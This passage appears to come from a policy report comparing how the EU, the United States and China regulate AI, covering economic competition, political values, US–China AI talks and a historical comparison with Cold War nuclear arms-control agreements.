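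According to the regulation's preamble, the date was postponed because technical standards were late, member countries had been slow to set up authorities, and keeping the original date risked a large increase in costs. The member governments put more weight on growth. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the law's adoption, a minister from Cyprus called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The release traces the wider programme of simplification to two reports on Europe's economy, including Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness.

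The EU stood to gain lower compliance costs and faster adoption of AI, especially among the small and medium-sized firms that make up most European companies. The law extends some of the concessions granted to these firms to slightly larger ones. It also removes machinery from the Act's direct requirements, although the Commission must write equivalent safety rules for it.

It is less clear whether this delay was undercutting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said it was "not about backing down from the rules". TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also cites media reports that American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns. But the law that introduced the delay also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Legal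 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the law's new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

The EU also left its main duties for frontier models in place. It might have relaxed these first if it had mainly wanted to compete with looser American and Chinese rules. Most of the companies they cover are American, so keeping the duties burdens European industry relatively little. This pattern is consistent with economic self-interest but does not prove it.

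The European Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Some critics wanted the law to go further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time.

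### Washington against the states and Brussels

The US government wants to stop American states from writing their own AI rules, a policy lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous.

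The administration gave both economic and national security reasons for a national AI policy framework. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House complained of "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". In the order itself, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it added that American leadership in AI will bring security and "dominance across many domains". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it saw as too burdensome. David Sacks, its AI adviser, said that 50 different state systems threatened innovation and America's lead in the AI race, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

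Sacks's statement combines two arguments. The complaint about 50 systems is that their rules don't match, and a single law would fix that whether it was strict or lax. Only the argument about a race, which concerns undercutting, favours lax rules. The administration relies on both arguments when it calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

Pre-emption has had little success in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that the Senate once rejected a broad version by 99 votes to 1. In the same article, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. Drezner made the same point about countries, arguing that rules cost more to change when people have invested more in them.

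The administration may have had more effect on Colorado. In May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued but before any court ruled, the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Colorado's legislators had already delayed the original law in 2025, before Trump's order, so federal pressure was not the only cause. California and New York have kept their laws on frontier models.

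Congress now has to choose whether federal AI rules will limit what states can require or set a minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which would give companies a single set of rules in those areas. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead. That would stop states from undercutting one another, though companies would still face different rules in different states. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte, a Republican, has not agreed to the changes.

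The United States has also pressed Europe over its digital rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought discriminated against American technology companies. That December, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The stated reason was economic, and American exporters stood to gain from lower costs and fewer fines.

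These threats mostly targeted digital taxes and rules for online platforms, not the AI Act. They may have made the EU more willing to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but it also had its own reasons for the delay. The Commission's power to fine frontier developers still took effect on schedule, even though those fines would fall mainly on American companies.

### Rival offers to developing countries

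Most countries will buy or borrow AI from abroad. China and the United States each want to supply it, partly because users may then adopt the supplier's technical standards too.

China's main offer is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the licences of leading Chinese models also let users modify them and sell products based on them. The models are often cheaper to run than American ones. In Geneva in July, Chinese officials and executives presented the models to ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia as a way to help their economies.

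WAICO adds training, joint research and a say in the rules, but its practical value is still uncertain. Thome (2026) writes in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* that little is known about what the organisation will do.

President Xi Jinping presented the offer as help for development and said that no single country should dominate AI. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Zheng that China also hopes to create overseas markets for its technology. This aim fits China's 2017 national AI plan, which called AI a new source of economic growth and set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

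In July 2025 the United States set up its own programme, by executive order, to export complete American AI systems, including chips, data centres, models and applications, with government help in financing them. The programme's stated aims, to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on rivals' technology, were strategic as well as economic. American companies stood to gain customers, and Washington hoped that its standards would spread with their products.

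The State Department also leads Pax Silica, a partnership launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

The American offer depends on buyers trusting that supply will continue. Capelouto reports that in June the US government suddenly restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, causing major disruption for foreign companies and governments that used them. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if its relations with the supplier worsen.

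A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that China's promises of partnership lead to dependence on its infrastructure and to "substandard" technical standards. Some foreign officials also worry about Chinese models' undisclosed training data and about answers that reflect Beijing's views on subjects such as Taiwan. Users can address some of these concerns by retraining open-weight models.

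Many buyers avoid choosing a side. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network, and Chinese state loans paid for it. Yet a senior Tanzanian technology official is developing a national AI model that local start-ups can build on either Chinese or American models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM system. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Such countries can get more by staying uncommitted as long as two suppliers are competing for them.

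The rivalry over AI is looser than the one over genetically modified crops. Countries are accepting technology and training from both sides without necessarily adopting either side's rules.

### What the G20 could agree on

The United States and China did sign one text together. On 2 September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries and the EU, adopted a joint statement in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all the members had agreed and that reaching agreement had taken "an enormous amount of work", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

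The ministers' stated reason was economic from the first paragraph, where they write of prosperity, productivity and growth. In the accompanying G20 document, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), they advise governments to use each industry's existing rules where they can and to limit new regulation to problems those rules cannot handle. They also ask regulators to count what is lost when adoption is delayed or forgone, which in the decision rule above is the benefit, B, that a refusal gives up.

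The United States hosted the meeting and gained broad agreement on its preferred approach. Other members got support for research and training, and a promise that they could keep their own laws. The G20 (2026) ministers call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", so the EU can endorse the text without repealing the AI Act, and China can keep its filing system.

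The statement is a sham, in Drezner's sense, when judged as a common standard for AI safety. Most of its commitments begin with phrases such as "we aim to", and many apply only "where appropriate". It has no shared test for frontier models, no duty to report incidents and no penalty for ignoring it. However, the ministers behind it did not claim to be writing common safety rules, and it may still influence how governments fund research or buy AI.

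China's behaviour in parallel talks suggests that the innovation statement required few concessions from its signatories. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted only part of a separate statement by G20 finance ministers because it objected to wording about trade imbalances and debt. China's signature on the innovation statement is also hard to reconcile with an opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), which presents the statement as the beginnings of an American answer to WAICO.

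### The case for different rules

Some economists and policy analysts see competition between rules as useful because governments can try different approaches, copy what works and drop what does not, while a single world standard might lock in an early mistake. The Carolina Principles rely on a version of this idea. They encourage regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try products under supervision with some rules relaxed, and ask governments to use the results when revising the law.

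There is some evidence of such learning in AI. New York has moved towards California's law, and the EU changed its timetable after seeing how the first parts of the AI Act worked. But governments can learn only from results they can see. California's planned summaries of safety incidents should help, though the federal government's tests of cyber capability are classified. Trial and error also works poorly for very rare disasters, since a country may go years without one under weak rules and conclude that the rules are fine.

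A second argument is that strict rules can spread without a treaty. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's car-emission standards, and the law professor Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect". If a market is too large to give up and separate versions are expensive to make, exporters build one product to the strictest standard and sell it everywhere. Drezner also doubted that competition for investment generally weakens rules. He pointed out that rich countries tightened financial regulation even though their own banks disliked it.

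The AI Act could have this effect because it covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. When a company that signed the European code tests a model and fixes a fault before release, American users of the same model benefit too.

But only some duties spread in this way. A company can label AI-generated images in one country and not in another, or report an accident only to EU authorities. It can also withhold a product from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in mainland China, so Chinese rules have little effect on what they sell elsewhere.

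The market with strict rules must also keep them strict. Europe's high-risk duties cannot yet have much effect on foreign companies, because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The EU gave final approval to delaying these duties the week before its representative warned of a race to the bottom at the UN's Geneva meeting in July.

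## How political and cultural values shape the rules

Some differences between AI laws come from political values such as public order, individual rights and free speech, rather than from economic interests. China tests chatbots for content that incites subversion, the EU entitles some rejected loan applicants to an explanation, and American judges strike down laws that restrict political satire. These measures do little to help a country's AI industry.

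A value such as dignity or stability is too vague for a company to follow, so lawmakers turn it into a duty or a prohibition. Regulators or courts then decide how to judge whether someone has broken it. The law must also settle who can act on a breach. An injured person might sue, a regulator might intervene, or a court might strike down the rule itself.

### Rights that individuals can use

If a bank in Madrid uses AI to help decide who gets a loan and rejects an applicant, *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act lets the applicant demand that the bank explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. *Recital 170*, in the Act's preamble, adds that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national market authority and still use any other legal remedy. The applicant may have to wait, though, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December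 2027.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, took a similar approach in its convention on AI. The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers AI that could significantly affect human rights (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments must ensure that people get enough information to contest decisions made using it and can complain to an authority. They must also consider banning uses of AI they judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

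The Council of Europe's AI convention is much looser than the AI Act. It applies directly to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover defence. A conference of the member governments will oversee it, but the convention creates no court. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) traced the drafts and found that negotiators lowered the level of protection, partly by regulating companies only indirectly. She argues that the principles could still guide the development of human rights law, which would give the convention some influence in court.

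Governments have chosen different ways to deal with companies under the Council of Europe's AI convention. A Dutch government treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, records that Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act. The convention's 21 signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but by October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

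### Control of public content

China's rules for chatbots protect social stability as the government defines it. Article 4 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires companies to uphold the "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image.

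*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, lists 31 kinds of risk to test for in an AI model's training data and answers. It has been in force since November 2025. Eight of the risks come under socialist values, a heading that also includes terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, and most of the others concern business ethics and personal rights such as privacy.

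Companies first sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Under the standard's reference method, they then build a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they update monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the socialist values and discrimination categories, and at least 20 for each of the other risks. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

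A Chinese AI standard requires a company to have 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". The second set is meant to keep companies from complying by making their models refuse to discuss politics. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

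China has since extended this approach to AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes rules that took effect in July and ban subversive content and services that make users emotionally dependent. Companies may not offer children virtual partners or family members. If a user shows signs of addiction, the company must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

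California and China both regulate companion chatbots. They have similar worries about children and chose a similar remedy, but they enforce it differently. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder at least every three hours for users whom the company knows to be children. An injured Californian can sue the company, whereas the Chinese rules rely on regulators to punish it.

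### Free speech and free markets

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what American governments can forbid or force people to say. In 2024 California banned much deceptive AI-made content about election candidates. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris that imitated her voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and later struck it down. Courts would almost certainly also strike down an American law that copied China's content standard.

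The US government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers that do not sell to the government can ignore the order.

American law also favours market freedom, mostly by not setting rules. A developer needs no federal licence to release a chatbot, and people it harms can sue afterwards.

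All three systems restrict some content. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of real people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. China's measures forbid obscene content and violations of a person's rights over their own image.

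### Bradford's three models

Anu Bradford, the law professor who described the "Brussels effect", gave the best-known account of these differences in *Digital Empires* (2023). She called the American model of digital regulation market-driven because it is based on trust in companies and limits government interference. She called the Chinese model state-driven because it uses technology to strengthen the state and its control, and the European model rights-driven because it protects individual rights and a fair distribution of the gains. Journalists still use similar labels. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes the United States as market-led, the EU as focused on regulation, and China as combining state investment with an active role in writing technical standards.

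Critics object that every jurisdiction has all three elements. China's 2021 privacy law, for example, much like the AI Act, gives people a right to an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on them. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's AI laws give the public little protection and mainly signal support for industry, which would make them more market-driven than they look.

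| | Rights | State control | Market freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Explanations of some high-risk decisions | Military and national security uses are exempt from the AI Act | Delay of high-risk duties to limit costs |
| China | Explanations of major automated decisions | Content tests and filing | Exemption for AI that companies do not offer to the public |
| United States | Users can sue over companion chatbots in California | The NSA decides which models are "covered" | No compulsory federal review of models |

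Bradford accepted that the models overlap and meant them to describe each system's main tendency. They work well for political speech, where the three systems differ sharply, but are a poor guide to whole laws. Someone who relied on them might not expect China to limit children's use of chatbots or the US government to keep a secret threshold for dangerous AI models.

### How deep the differences go

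Early research compared statements of principle. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of the documents, but no principle appeared in all of them. The documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to carry them out. Most of the documents came from rich countries. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents and also found many common principles.

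Governments can easily agree to support "transparency" because the term can mean almost anything. Under the EU's AI Act, it includes giving a borrower an explanation of a lending decision made using AI. China's content standard also has a section on transparency, which requires companies to tell users about a service's limitations and the data it collects.

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued that misunderstanding between cultures undermined trust more than fundamental disagreement did. They also thought that countries could agree on practical measures without first agreeing on the values behind them. They recommended translating more key documents and holding more joint research meetings.

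Translation remains a problem. The Chinese drafters of the content standard used "security" in its English title, but CSET's translators chose "safety" because they thought it fitted the contents better. Arcesati notes in *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Western official who hears China call for "controllable" AI may therefore overestimate or underestimate how far the two sides agree.

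But better translation would not settle every dispute. American officials can read China's list of banned content in English, and they object to the bans themselves.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed that no AI system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. The participants had chosen to attend a meeting about AI safety and did not speak for their governments. Even so, their agreement is hard to explain if Chinese and Western ideas of danger are fundamentally different.

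Public preferences about AI differ somewhat by culture. Xiao Ge and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, found that Chinese respondents cared more than European Americans about feeling connected to AI and less about controlling it. But these preferences evidently do not pass directly into law, since China's government wrote national rules against emotional dependence on AI, while the US government has no equivalent.

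### What governments and others told the UN

Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the written consultation before the UN's Global Dialogue, while most other groups put safety first, according to a UN release on EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). More than 500 of some 1,500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

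The ranking shows less disagreement than it might seem to. The submission form, reproduced in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), let respondents choose up to four of seven themes, so a government could pick both capacity-building and safety. Respondents also volunteered, and a different mix of organisations might have produced a different order.

Culture is an unlikely cause of this split, because governments and campaigners from the same countries can have different priorities. In a civil society submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance asked for agreed "red lines" against some uses of AI. CCIA (2026), an American technology industry group, wanted companies to take part on an equal footing with governments.

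Governments have practical reasons to put capacity first. A speaker at a United Nations session in July said that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A minister in a country without computers or specialists may worry about safety but still need to hire people before anyone can test a model.

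### The AI summits

If culture determined a country's position on AI, that position should change slowly. The declarations from four AI summits allow a rough test.

| Summit | Main subject of the text | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
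| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, by TRT World's count | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and its benefits | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Paris summit ended three weeks after a new US president, Donald Trump, took office. Vice President JD Vance warned delegates there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A year later, the Trump administration endorsed the voluntary New Delhi text, but its delegate told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

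Britain's Labour government signed the Council of Europe convention but refused to sign the Paris text five months later. It objected that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The texts also differed, so a government could sign one and refuse the next without changing its position. China signed the texts before and after Seoul, and its refusal there might reflect the wording or its relations with the other governments at the time. Neither explanation depends on American, British or Chinese culture, which did not change and then change back in just over two years.

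China has also changed what it says about the dangers of AI. Arcesati notes that in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi made his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, says that when Chinese models lagged, the country's decision-makers gave low priority to the safety of foundation models (general-purpose models that companies build other products on). In her view, their tone changed as Chinese models came closer to the most advanced in the world. If she is right, other governments may worry more about such risks as their own companies catch up.

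### What values still explain

Values best explain which policies governments keep when others change. China's ban on subversive content has appeared in each new set of rules since 2023, regardless of what China has signed internationally. The First Amendment binds both Democratic and Republican administrations. The EU delayed its requirements for high-risk systems but kept the right to an explanation.

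Political institutions seem to shape AI rules more than inherited culture does. Taiwan shares a language and many traditions with mainland China, but it is a democracy. Its AI law of December 2025 sets out principles such as privacy, human autonomy and accountability, and does not require chatbots to pass a test of political content.

These commitments limit what an international agreement can cover. The United States could not adopt China's content standard without breaching its constitution, and China's government is unlikely to give that standard up. Neither obstacle would prevent the two countries from agreeing on how to test whether a model can carry out a cyber attack.

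## How rival powers came to agree on nuclear limits

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several nuclear limits while they aimed missiles at each other's cities and armed opposite sides in Vietnam. Their first attempt, in 1946, had failed. They hardly trusted each other more by the 1960s, but what each stood to lose had changed.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. That month Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission.

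The plan would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Governments could have done safer work, such as medical research, under licence from the authority. The American experts behind the idea, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspectors could never keep up with rival governments that ran their own dangerous plants, so they concluded that no government should run one.

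Baruch put the steps in a strict order. Governments would first sign a treaty, hand the dangerous activities to the Authority and let its inspectors in. They would also agree on punishments, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would wait until this system worked before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had, and passed on everything it knew about making them. The plan set no date for this.

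Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. All countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months of a treaty taking effect, and would work out controls separately. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

The order of steps in each plan would have left one side vulnerable if the other stopped halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

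Soviet leaders had another reason to think the plan would preserve the American lead. Even after the last American bomb was gone, American scientists would know how to build another, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop their research before they learned how. Most members of the Authority would probably also have been friendly to the United States.

The Commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approach went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor, in Moscow, five days before the vote, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

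A fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. Carl Robichaud, who directs nuclear grants at the charity Longview Philanthropy, writes in *Asterisk* that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He quotes Gromyko, who judged 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not either.

### Cuba and the agreements of 1963

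In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. But Kennedy could not be sure of destroying every Soviet weapon in a first strike, and a few surviving weapons could have killed millions of Americans.

Neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, fully controlled events. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane. The same day the US Navy dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Messages were also slow. One letter from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy. To save time, Khrushchev used Moscow radio to announce his final decision to withdraw the missiles.

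The two governments fixed the communication problem first. In June 1963 they signed a memorandum setting up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline". It used teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech. An annex specified the cable route, equipment and encryption, and the link opened ten weeks after the signing. The agreement didn't limit any weapons, so neither side risked losing ground in the arms race.

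In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Negotiations for a complete ban had failed because the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check whether tremors were earthquakes or underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from a distance, so the negotiators banned those and did not ban underground testing. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

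The Cuban missile crisis was one of several causes of the test ban. Talks had begun in 1958, partly because radioactive fallout in milk had alarmed people. Moscow was also quarrelling with China, which opposed the treaty. But the United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. A year later Khrushchev accepted much the same terms. The crisis seems to have made him more willing to agree.

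### A partnership to keep others out

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In a secret study described by Robichaud, his defence secretary expected eight new nuclear states within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Several were American allies or friends, so the United States could not treat the spread of nuclear weapons as only a Soviet problem.

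In July 1963, Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about stopping China's bomb programme, possibly by force. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

The superpowers found it easier to cooperate on a general rule. Robichaud calls this a "tacit partnership" and says serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. The main obstacle was West Germany. Washington had proposed a NATO fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, crewed by several member countries, partly to give the West Germans a share in nuclear defence. The Soviet Union, which had lost more than 20 million people in its war with Germany, would not accept a treaty that allowed such a fleet.

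The United States gave up its plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, and by the end of 1966 it had settled the main wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with the Soviet Union. In August 1967 the two countries submitted identical drafts, with the article on inspection left blank because they still disagreed about it. The NPT opened for signature in July 1968. It required much more of other countries than of the two superpowers, which kept their weapons.

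Each superpower also pressed its own allies not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States offered military protection to allies that went without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. Without these efforts, a treaty between the two would have had much less effect.

### Fear, parity and exclusion

Three causes could explain why the rivals agreed to nuclear limits after 1962. They may have feared the same disaster. They may have become roughly equal in strength, so that a limit no longer favoured one side. Or they may have wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

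| Proposal or agreement | Shared fear | Parity | Interest in keeping others out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | Weak: only one side had the bomb | No | The Soviet Union was itself among those kept out |
| Hotline, 1963 | Strong, after Cuba | No | None |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Strong, including fear of fallout | No | Some, mainly towards China |
| NPT, 1968 | Present | Close in long-range missiles, but not in warheads | Strong |
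| First limits on their own missiles, 1972 | Present | Roughly | None |

Fear explains the hotline better than it explains the other agreements, because earlier scares, such as the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the Korean War, had produced no nuclear agreement.

Vulnerability explains the 1963 test ban treaty better than parity, since a country can be far ahead and still be unable to prevent its own destruction. Parity cannot explain the treaty because the United States had more than seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union at the time. Parity mattered more in 1972, when the two sides first limited their own long-range missiles, because each would have been reluctant to freeze its forces while clearly behind. New START, the last treaty in that line, lapsed in February 2026.

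The American and Soviet wish to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons best explains the NPT, and it predates the Cuban missile crisis. The UN General Assembly had unanimously backed an Irish call for such a treaty in December 1961, ten months before the crisis. The crisis may have made the two governments more willing to work together, but it did not create their interest in a treaty.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich warns against oversimplifying this history. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that many early officials thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and that it took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority, the IAEA. None of the three causes explains its creation well. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 to share civilian technology and limit the bomb's spread, but also to claim American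 leadership in the field.

### American and Chinese talks on AI

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls it "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the American think tank Brookings, because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda and came expecting different things.

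Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made such a statement before.

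The planned second round of talks never took place after Donald Trump returned to office. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how the talks were revived. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Washington's lead on the subject, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (terrorists and criminals).

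When Xi visited Washington in late September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also planned to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

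Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would go further than a warning line, because each side would learn something about how the other judges danger.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only a broader appeal from Xi for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

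| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Where it is written | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | No joint text | |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate American and Chinese summaries | What counts as human control, and how to check it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To open a dialogue | Chinese Foreign Ministry statement | The agenda |
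| Washington, September 2026 | To hold the dialogue and set up an incident channel | White House fact sheet and Chinese statement | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions | Nowhere; Bessent described it on television | Which decisions it covers |

The written commitments are summaries that each government issued separately. Neither side has published a signed text like the hotline memorandum, which had an annex on cables and machines. According to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in the Brazilian news magazine Veja, the governments still had to work out details of the incident channel on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

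The unwritten promise is also vague. In the interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and then to a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target during a battle might break the first version but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

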